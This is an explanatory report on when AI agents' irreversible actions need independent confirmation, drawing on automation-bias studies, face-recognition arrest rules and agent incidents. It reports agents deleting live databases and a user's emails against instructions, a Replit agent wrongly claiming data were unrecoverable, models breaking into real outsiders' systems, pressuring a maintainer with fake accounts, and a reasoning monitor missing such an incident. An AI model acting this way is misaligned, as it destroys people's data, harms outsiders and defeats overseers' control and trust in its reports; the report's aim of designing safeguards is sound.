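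AI advice can still improve results overall. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers. A reviewer who relies on a good system will often do better on average but become worse at catching that system's mistakes. When the reviewer's job is to stop the rare wrong deletion, catching those mistakes matters more than doing better on average.

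One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI. But an early judgement doesn't remove the machine's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one in their final assessments. Time pressure made the effect stronger, and more experienced participants relied on the AI less.

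To test whether the order of consultation matters, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025, *From Tool to Teammate*) randomly assigned 70 American physicians either to consult an AI from the start or to write down their own answers first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did about 9 percentage points better.

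These results don't favour having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer, but they don't show which order is better for catching the AI's errors. The AI alone scored higher than physicians without it, so following its advice was usually a good idea. A safeguard matters when the AI is wrong, and an average score doesn't separate out those cases. Ghanem's view that reviewers lose their independence when they see the machine's verdict first is still untested.

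The trial also found signs that the physicians influenced the AI. In the doctor-first group, the physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but its answers seemed to move towards the physicians' answers. To keep both judgements separate, the shop would have to collect the engineer's and the checker's answers before either had access to the other's.

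### Do people and models miss different things?

People learn from different experiences than language models do, so they may make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written medical cases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians had done so 55% to 65% of the time.

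Two models were more likely to agree with each other than with a physician, especially when both models were wrong. Adding one physician therefore improved every model's results, even though most models outperformed the average physician.

The physicians' errors were still not independent of the models'. The average physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases a given model missed. The coincident-failure ratio was therefore about 1.3 to 1.4, higher than the 1.1 for Anthropic's testers. But the physicians were far more useful, because the average physician caught about a third of a model's misses, while the testers caught 5% of the checker's misses. The physicians also gave their answers without seeing the models' answers, unlike an engineer who reads an agent's summary.

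The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. A smaller study of a newer model is less encouraging. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases. The model got 36 right. In each of the other four, most physicians at both levels were also wrong, so a majority vote of either group would have corrected none of the model's mistakes. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but as models improve, their remaining mistakes may increasingly be ones that people also make.

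### The case for human approval

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that human approval often fails, but blame the way companies organise it. Agents produce more material than a person can follow, and relying on agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Besides having reviewers commit to a view first, they suggest grouping related actions into one review, enforcing breaks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

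*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that circumstances affect how much a reviewer catches. In the study, 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote subtly faulty code. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), nearly three times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. The tasks were very different, but the programmers had a whole piece of work to examine and a written list of what it should do. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect.

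The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. Their attention also seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this small comparison is reliable, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert.

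Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better displays would be enough, because explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports that doubt. It tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

The proposed reforms are sensible, but most come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has shown that the full set works for agents. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

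Others defend human oversight but not approval of every action. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that people mainly need to be able to step in when it matters. Stepping in works well for a long series of edits the user can undo, but it wouldn't save orders_2, because the deletion could finish before anyone noticed it.

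A better reason to ask a person is that they may know something the agent and its checker don't. Only the developer knows what "old" was supposed to mean, and the engineers may be the only ones who know about last month's move. Petrov's doubts in 1983 also came partly from knowledge outside the warning system. Even Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

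The engineer can press an approve button without recalling any of that knowledge. The shop could instead ask, "Which database takes live orders now?" before mentioning the planned deletion. The engineer can't answer that out of habit and hasn't yet seen the agent's claim. If the answer is orders_2, the software can block the deletion.

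## What evidence would have stopped recent agent accidents?

Asking the engineer which database takes live orders would expose the stale settings file, but it wouldn't reveal that the backups had stopped working. To choose the right question, the shop needs to know how agents go wrong. Recent accidents offer some guidance, because we can often work out what the agent assumed and which available fact contradicted it. Most accounts come from the people who lost the data, and they often quote an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which may not describe how it reached the decision.

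### Three deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it ran into a problem with its login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. That volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

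The agent apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. Looking up which systems used the volume should have exposed the mistake.

Two other facts were reasons to stop. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so one command destroyed both. According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent's access token came from a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company hadn't realised the token could do this, so asking Crane about it might not have helped.

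Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described the loss of months of data, but Railway later reported recovering it. The deletion was probably R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale because recovery needed outside help. When the agent deleted the database, it had no evidence that the data could be recovered.

The July 2026 accident that Antipov reported is the most similar to the orders_2 example. An agent mistook a production database for a test one. Recent customer activity would probably have shown that the database was in production, whatever made it look like a test copy. A trial restore beforehand could have shown that the backups were incomplete.

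A year earlier, Replit's coding agent wiped a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Lemkin said in posts from July 2025 that he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent attributed the deletion to panicking when its database queries returned nothing. The database had held records on more than 1,200 executives. If those records were still there when the queries came back empty, counting them through a different connection would have shown that the empty results were wrong.

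The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. An agent's claim that data are permanently lost needs checking as much as its claim that they are safe to delete.

The agents at PocketOS and Replit both had instructions that should have prevented the deletions. But the instructions were only text, and each agent had working access to the live data whether or not it followed them.

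### The inbox and the lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her real inbox after using it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails.

The real inbox was much larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that this led to compaction, in which an agent running out of room replaces earlier parts of its conversation with a summary. The agent lost the instruction to wait in the process. Weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were weak evidence about the real one, because the smaller inbox apparently never caused this problem.

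Yue's original message showed that the agent did not have permission to delete the emails. Looking more closely at the emails would not have helped, since they were in the right inbox and the agent may even have been right about which ones she no longer wanted. If the mail software had stored her instruction separately and refused deletions until she approved them, the agent could have lost the instruction without doing any damage.

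Yue also tried to stop the agent from her phone. Willison describes her screenshots, in which the agent keeps running deletion commands while she sends it urgent messages. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Her messages could work only if the agent acted on them, so they couldn't serve as an emergency stop.

### Real companies mistaken for part of an exercise

The people in charge can also give an agent false information. Anthropic investigated four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had given Claude models security exercises that required finding hidden data on a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In each case, a model broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

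In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. Evidence that the system was real was therefore available throughout, and the model could interpret it correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

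An unreleased research model ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. Its decision to stop may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its website was reachable and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. Anthropic replayed this part of the incident with different information added:

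| Information added | Runs in which the model engaged with the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already believed it was. Evidence about permission worked because it contradicted the model's mistaken assumption.

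How the operator asks about permission may also matter. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but it always conceded that it had no authority when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system. Before deleting orders_2, the shop's agent could likewise be required to identify the message in which the developer gave permission, and software could check that the message exists.

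In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run, which also included a break-in at an outside organisation. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to abandon its task, the model used it in every replay that started soon after its target went down. A block is probably more effective if the agent also has an acceptable way to stop.

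### When the agent knows and goes ahead anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar exercises with Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

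Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation to see what would have stopped the model. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary it was working from, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16.

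The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". This stopped most of the attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked but may have suspected that it was in a safety test.

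Anthropic's experiments on its own incident gave a partly different result. With hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays at one point, up from 11%, but went ahead just as often. But one line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet stopped every attempt by the original route, although the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

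Timing may explain some of the difference, though the two organisations also studied different incidents. Anthropic put its line in the result the model had just read, whereas AISI edited a summary, after which the model could continue for up to 50 turns. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old. A fact that an agent confirmed an hour ago may therefore have little influence on what it does now.

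These were cybersecurity exercises in which the models were supposed to attack something and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the rates may not apply to an agent tidying up databases. Newer models also seem to do better. In AISI's 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were in a safety test, so AISI couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

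Confirming a fact therefore helps only if the agent acts on it or something else enforces it. Suppose the odds that a deletion is right start at 99 to 1, and a query for the latest order correctly flags 95% of wrong deletions and clears 95% of right ones. If the deletion tool blocks every flagged deletion, the odds that a deletion that goes ahead is right rise to about 1,900 to 1. If the agent instead reads the result and ignores 12% of the warnings, as Mythos 5 did with "DO NOT ATTACK", the odds are below 600 to 1, even though the query is just as accurate.

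A second model may not provide this enforcement. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

### How often do agents exceed their authority?

Accidents that reach the news can't show how often agents overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 286 test tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. Each task listed actions that the user's request did not cover. In one, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. The software didn't prevent the agent from posting, but the task didn't require it.

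The researchers ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

The agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so success was not a sign of good behaviour. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led them to overstep more often than hostile instructions did (23.5% compared with 17.6%). They overstepped slightly less often when doing so would directly cause harm (17.9% compared with 20.8%), but the difference could be due to chance. It would therefore be risky to assume that an agent will be more careful when an action is dangerous.

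The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, which probably raises the figure. But they counted only the actions on each task's list, so they may have missed other kinds of overstepping. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so they couldn't reproduce the kind of long session in which OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction.

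Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task, but they didn't test whether asking caused it. Agents may ask more often when they are already being careful.

Even agents that asked the user questions overstepped in about one run in seven. An AI model played the user and was told to refuse any proposed action that would overstep. So in most of these runs, the agent probably asked about something else or ignored the refusal.

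### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

Querying the live system is the most direct way to test a belief about its current state. A query would probably have saved the databases at PocketOS and in the July 2026 case, but it couldn't have shown OpenClaw that the agent lacked permission. Someone or something also has to interpret the result, and Mythos 5 and the research model both misread good evidence. The shop can avoid that step by having the deletion tool refuse to delete any database that has received an order in the past 30 days, however the agent interprets the order. If the query returns nothing, the tool should also refuse until it has confirmed that it queried the right server.

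A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything. At PocketOS, a complete list would have included the live database and its backups. The list wouldn't show whether anyone still needed them, so a person or a rule would have to determine that. Yue had effectively asked for a dry run when she told OpenClaw to suggest deletions and wait, but the agent could skip it. A mail program could enforce the dry run by deleting only emails on a list she had approved.

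A backup test can show how much harm a mistaken deletion would do, though not whether the deletion is right. Suppose the shop restores last night's backup on a separate server and finds that losing orders_2 would do 50 units of harm, not 10,000. The agent would then need odds of only 50 to 1, and it already has 99 to 1. But the backup must survive the deletion. At PocketOS, a trial restore could have succeeded beforehand, but deleting the original volume would still have deleted the backups.

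Fixed rules can stop an agent that misreads or ignores the evidence, if software enforces them. A domain token that couldn't delete storage would have prevented the PocketOS deletion by that route. Railway later added a delay before deletions take effect, which gives the owner time to notice a mistake. After the Replit accident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Rules like these can also block legitimate work, and an agent may find a route they don't cover, as some did in the tests of auto mode.

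A formal proof can close some of those gaps. It shows mathematically that a program or a set of permissions can never do a certain thing, whatever requests it receives, whereas ordinary tests try only some requests. An engineer might prove, for example, that no domain token can ever delete a volume. But the proof applies to the real system only if its definitions describe that system accurately. If the shop's records mislabel orders_2 as a test database, software that provably never deletes anything labelled "live" could still delete it. A proof also can't establish what Yue wanted done with her emails.

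The owner is the best source on that. To keep the answer independent of the agent, the deletion software can contact the owner directly, describe the target from the system's own records and wait for a reply that the agent can't write or edit. This would have protected Yue's inbox, and it might have stopped Opus 4.7 if the question had gone to the real company. Asking the owner causes delays, though, and owners may approve out of habit if they are asked too often.

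Owners can also be wrong about their own systems. Crane's company didn't know what its token could do, and Anthropic's staff would presumably have said, if asked, that their models had no internet access. Trying to reach an outside website from every machine before the exercise began could have shown that the models did have access.

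## Where do existing rules already demand independent confirmation?

A test like that helps only if someone remembers to run it, so some laws and workplace rules make a second check compulsory. The closest parallels to an agent's irreversible actions come from face recognition, where a computer's mistaken match can put an innocent person in jail, and releasing them later doesn't give back the time. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that a Tennessee woman is suing for $10 million after six months in detention over thefts in North Dakota.

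### Two people under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act's recital 17 describes remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing data such as facial images with a database. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, adds that the people who confirm a match must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

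The article doesn't define "separately", and the Act's recital 73, which explains the rule, makes the requirement easy to meet. The two people can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and a log that records both verifications can be enough.

The rule doesn't require either person to look beyond the match. Two trained people could comply by each comparing the camera image with the database photo. They would probably catch some bad matches that a tired operator would accept, but both could mistake an innocent lookalike for the suspect. The equivalent in the shop would be two engineers separately reading the same settings file.

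The article also makes an exception for the organisations most likely to arrest someone. The duty doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The police aren't exempt automatically, but a government can exempt them by law, which it can't do for private companies.

Nobody has had to comply with the two-person check yet, so there is no record of whether it prevents mistakes. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the date in *Article 113* to 2 December 2027. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that this date covers biometrics. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists a longer delay for AI in certain large EU computer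 systems, which has until 31 December 2030 to comply if it is in use before 2 August 2027.

### What Detroit requires before an arrest

Detroit's rules are stricter, and they came out of a wrongful arrest. After a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop, the police ran a face search that returned Robert Williams as a possible match. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, the police then showed six photos to a Shinola employee who had seen the thief only on surveillance video. The employee picked Williams. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Williams, argues that even a basic check of his whereabouts would have shown that he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time.

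The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the police directives that the city agreed to follow. It lets the court enforce the agreement for four years, during which the city may not weaken the new protections.

The central rule is that police can't make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up identification, but also need "additional independent reliable evidence". The directive's examples include phone data, DNA, a timeline and eyewitness testimony, but it doesn't define independence. Eyewitness testimony is the most doubtful example, because the same resemblance can mislead both the software and the witness. The arrest rule lists no exception for urgent cases.

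The directive also requires several signatures. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner before a detective receives a match. They look at the same image, so they add further judgment but no new evidence. Two commanders must later approve any arrest in writing, on a form that lists the further evidence, such as a DNA or fingerprint match. Their signatures are worth more because they can assess evidence beyond the face search.

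The examiner's report must include details that could count against the match, including the image's defects, any editing, and how many other photos of the same person were in the database. That count includes photos the search failed to return, according to ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). If the database held six photos of a man and the software picked out only one, its failure to return the other five would be a reason to doubt the match. Detectives must attach the report to any warrant request for the person it names.

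### Why a line-up can repeat the machine's mistake

A face search looks for the people in a database who most resemble the suspect. If the real offender isn't in the database, any match will be false, as Detroit's directive warns. The match may be an innocent lookalike, and a larger database will tend to contain a closer one. A witness who remembers the offender's face is likely to pick that person because of the same resemblance. The ACLU calls the result a rigged line-up.

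Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds that a matched man is the robber are even, and that a witness would pick the real robber out of a line-up 60% of the time. If the police had found an innocent suspect through unrelated evidence, the witness might pick him by mistake 5% of the time, so an identification would raise the odds to 12 to 1. But if software had found him by searching for faces like the robber's, the witness might pick him 30% of the time, and an identification would raise the odds to only 2 to 1. A detective who treated the witness as independent of the software would therefore overstate the odds sixfold.

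The other people in the line-up, known as fillers, offer some protection. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers draw mistaken picks away from an innocent suspect, but not when the suspect stands out. If software chose the suspect because he resembles the offender, he can easily stand out from fillers the police chose to fit a general description. Using the search's other results as fillers might reduce this difference, but Detroit tells its officers to avoid fillers who look almost identical to the suspect, including images from face searches.

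In the Williams case, even a fair set of fillers would not have made the employee an independent witness. The employee knew the thief's face only from the surveillance video, which also supplied the image for the face search. Detroit now allows line-ups only for witnesses who saw the suspect in person. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photos one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search. The line-up can't use the photo of the suspect that the search found, although another photo still shows the same face.

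Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must also make sure that independent, reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime. This is probably the most useful of the line-up rules, though it doesn't make the witness more independent. If phone records were ten times as likely for a guilty man as for an innocent one, they would raise even odds to 10 to 1, and the line-up would then double them to 20 to 1, so most of the support would come from the phone records.

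### Have these rules prevented wrongful arrests?

Detroit's earlier rules for facial recognition relied on signatures and warnings. A 2019 policy required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it, and it prohibited arrests based on a match alone. The department told Michigan Public that it had introduced three independent sign-offs after the Williams case (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

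In February 2023, Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. A face search had produced her photo, and the victim, who unlike the Shinola employee had been at the crime, then picked her from a line-up. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024), the ACLU argues that the false match tainted the investigation. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

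A federal judge in Kentucky was stricter in November 2026, in a case that rested on a face recognition match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling let Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud, continue his lawsuit, but it didn't decide whether the detective was liable. The two decisions are compatible because Woodruff's case also involved a line-up. Together they suggest that a court may reject a match alone but still accept corroboration derived from it.

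Telling the police that a match is only a lead doesn't seem to be enough. According to the complaint in Osorio's case, his local police department already had that policy. The ACLU of Maryland writes that in most known wrongful arrests of this kind, the police had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. The ACLU counts at least 14 publicly known cases in the United States. We can't tell from that count how often warnings work, because it excludes arrests that a warning prevented.

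Detroit has used face recognition much less since the settlement. BridgeDetroit reports about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, a decline the department credits to the stricter rules. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest a lookalike, but only one search in 2025 produced a lead, so the evidence rule had almost nothing to block that year. Some of the searches that no longer happen might have found real offenders, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

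The department keeps no figures on how many searches lead to arrests or convictions. The settlement also required an audit of past arrests and warrants that followed a match, to find any that lacked independent evidence. The department confirmed in 2026 that the audit was finished, but couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. The rules bind only Detroit, but EFF, a digital rights group, found that roughly 580 agencies and their subdivisions have desktop access to the Michigan State Police's face-search system.

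### When investigators leave out contrary evidence

A Florida lawsuit illustrates how a second check can fail even when someone does it. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, describes new allegations by Robert Dillon, whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a girl out of a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. An officer had reported a "93%" similarity between Dillon and the suspect. That figure is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that the two are the same person. The image of the suspect was a phone photo of a screen playing surveillance footage.

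Three days later, according to the proposed complaint, an analyst ran the suspect's photo through several face-recognition programs and found no match, but nobody told the investigating department. The investigating officer also requested licence-plate records for Dillon's truck and motorcycle. The records showed neither vehicle during the period he asked about, but he left the request and its result out of his warrant application. The police showed a line-up only to the restaurant's manager, who hadn't witnessed the encounter. The judge signed the warrant, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months after the arrest. These are allegations, and the city opposes adding them to the case.

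Neither negative result would have cleared Dillon, because the other programs worked from the same poor image and he could have travelled in a different vehicle. But both would have given the judge a reason to ask for more evidence. A rule that requires supporting evidence can still fail if the investigator can leave out evidence that doesn't support the claim. An agent could do the same by running three queries about orders_2 and reporting only the one that supports the deletion.

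### Two-person control and independent verifiers

Older two-person rules mostly protect against a different danger, which is one person acting alone. Under the American military's two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. This protects against sabotage and slips. But when two launch officers check that an order is authentic, they don't learn whether the warning behind it was true, so an order the president gave because of a false alarm would still pass their check.

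Banks often require one employee to enter a large payment and another to release it. This makes theft by a single employee harder, but if the account number came from a forged invoice, the second employee may check the payment against that same invoice. Calling the supplier on a phone number the bank's customer already had on file would provide new evidence. In Zanolini's payment experiment, too, adding sources helped more than adding votes.

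IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, calls for more separation than a second signature does. As Ghanem explains, fully independent verifiers must be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Separate management and funding make it easier for verifiers to report bad news. Verifiers also usually test the software, which produces new evidence about how it behaves.

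Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, or different models with the same blind spots. He therefore wants engineers to measure the coincident-failure ratio for each developer-verifier pair instead of inferring independence from an organisation chart. He acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and test software all fail together, though results for pairs of models make it plausible.

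### Rules that keep a human in control

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which it had not yet used in training. According to the magazine THE Journal, the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions would help someone stop an agent about to delete orders_2, but only if that person already knew the deletion was a mistake.

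Nuclear policy has a similar limit. A US defence law passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. After talks in November 2026, the US treasury secretary said both countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. None of these commitments specifies what evidence the human must have.

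### Which rules require new evidence?

| Rule | What it requires | Is new evidence required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two trained people verify a match | No |
| Detroit, before a detective receives a match | Two examiners and a supervisor sign | No |
| Detroit, before an arrest | Evidence beyond the match and line-up, plus two commanders' approval | Yes |
| Military two-person rule | Two authorised people are present | No |
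| Bank payment approval | A second employee releases the payment | Only if the bank also requires an outside check |
| IEEE 1012 | A separate organisation verifies the software | Usually, through testing |
| US nuclear policy | Humans act to carry out a launch decision | No |

Detroit's arrest rule comes closest to what the shop needs because it specifies which kinds of agreement don't count as confirmation. A similar rule for orders_2 would exclude anything copied from the settings file and require evidence such as the time of the latest order.

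## What would a workable requirement have to specify?

Police officers know when they are about to make an arrest, so Detroit's rule doesn't need to explain when it applies, but a rule for agents must. If it covered only live databases, it wouldn't protect orders_2, because the settings file mistakenly lists it as a test copy, and the same mistake that makes the deletion wrong would keep the check from running.

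### Which actions trigger the check?

The simplest trigger is the label that comes with each tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, but warns developers not to trust these labels unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels on 481 tools with their own draft ratings and found differences for 118, though neither set is reliable enough to judge the other by. For 20 tools, following the labels would have let the agent skip an approval that the draft ratings called for, and for 41 it would have added an approval that the ratings did not call for.

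Labelling a whole tool is also too coarse, because one database tool can both read and delete. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore examines the details of each request and puts anything it doesn't recognise in R4, the most serious class. They suggest that agents act freely at R0, act and then notify someone at R1, and ask at R2 unless the action fits a pre-approved budget. At R3 agents would ask every time, and at R4 they would never act on their own.

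A broad trigger causes many interruptions. A policy of asking at R2 and above would have paused the agent 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded ordinary runs, or about 1.6 times per run. Asking only about the most severe actions would have reduced this to 1,087 pauses but missed 20 of the 29 attack actions the researchers could identify.

For orders_2, the shop could define the trigger by effect, so that it covers any command that removes a database or its backups, whichever tool the agent uses and whatever the database's label. The people who run the database should list these commands, since the agent could repeat its mistake if it classified them itself.

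### Ghanem's five criteria

The most detailed proposal for what should happen next comes from Ghanem, who published it in July 2026 for software security. It is a reasoned design and reports no new experiment. It asks five things about an action:

- Consequence: how much harm would it do if it were wrong?
- Reversibility: can someone undo it, and how quickly? Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
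- Time-criticality: must the decision come before a competent person could review it?
- Verifiability: is there a check on the relevant fact that is independent of the agent?
- Adversarial exposure: could an attacker shape the information behind the action, or does the action change the models and checks themselves?

The answers set the highest level of autonomy the agent may have:

| Level | Who acts | Main conditions |
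|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person acts, perhaps with information from the AI | None |
| L1 | The AI proposes, and a person decides and acts | Hard to verify, and either serious or exposed to attackers |
| L2 | The AI acts after a person approves that action | Serious or hard to reverse, with time for review |
| L3 | The AI acts within limits set in advance, and a person can stop it | Reversible or verifiable but too urgent for review, or only one L4 condition missing |
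| L4 | The AI acts, and people may hear about it afterwards | Easily reversible, minor, verifiable and not exposed |

Some decisions always stay with people, such as widening the agent's limits, disabling a control or replacing a model.

Deleting orders_2 by mistake would have a serious consequence and, without a tested backup, would be hard to reverse. The deletion can wait, because another week of storage costs almost nothing. If only staff can edit the settings file, exposure to attackers is low.

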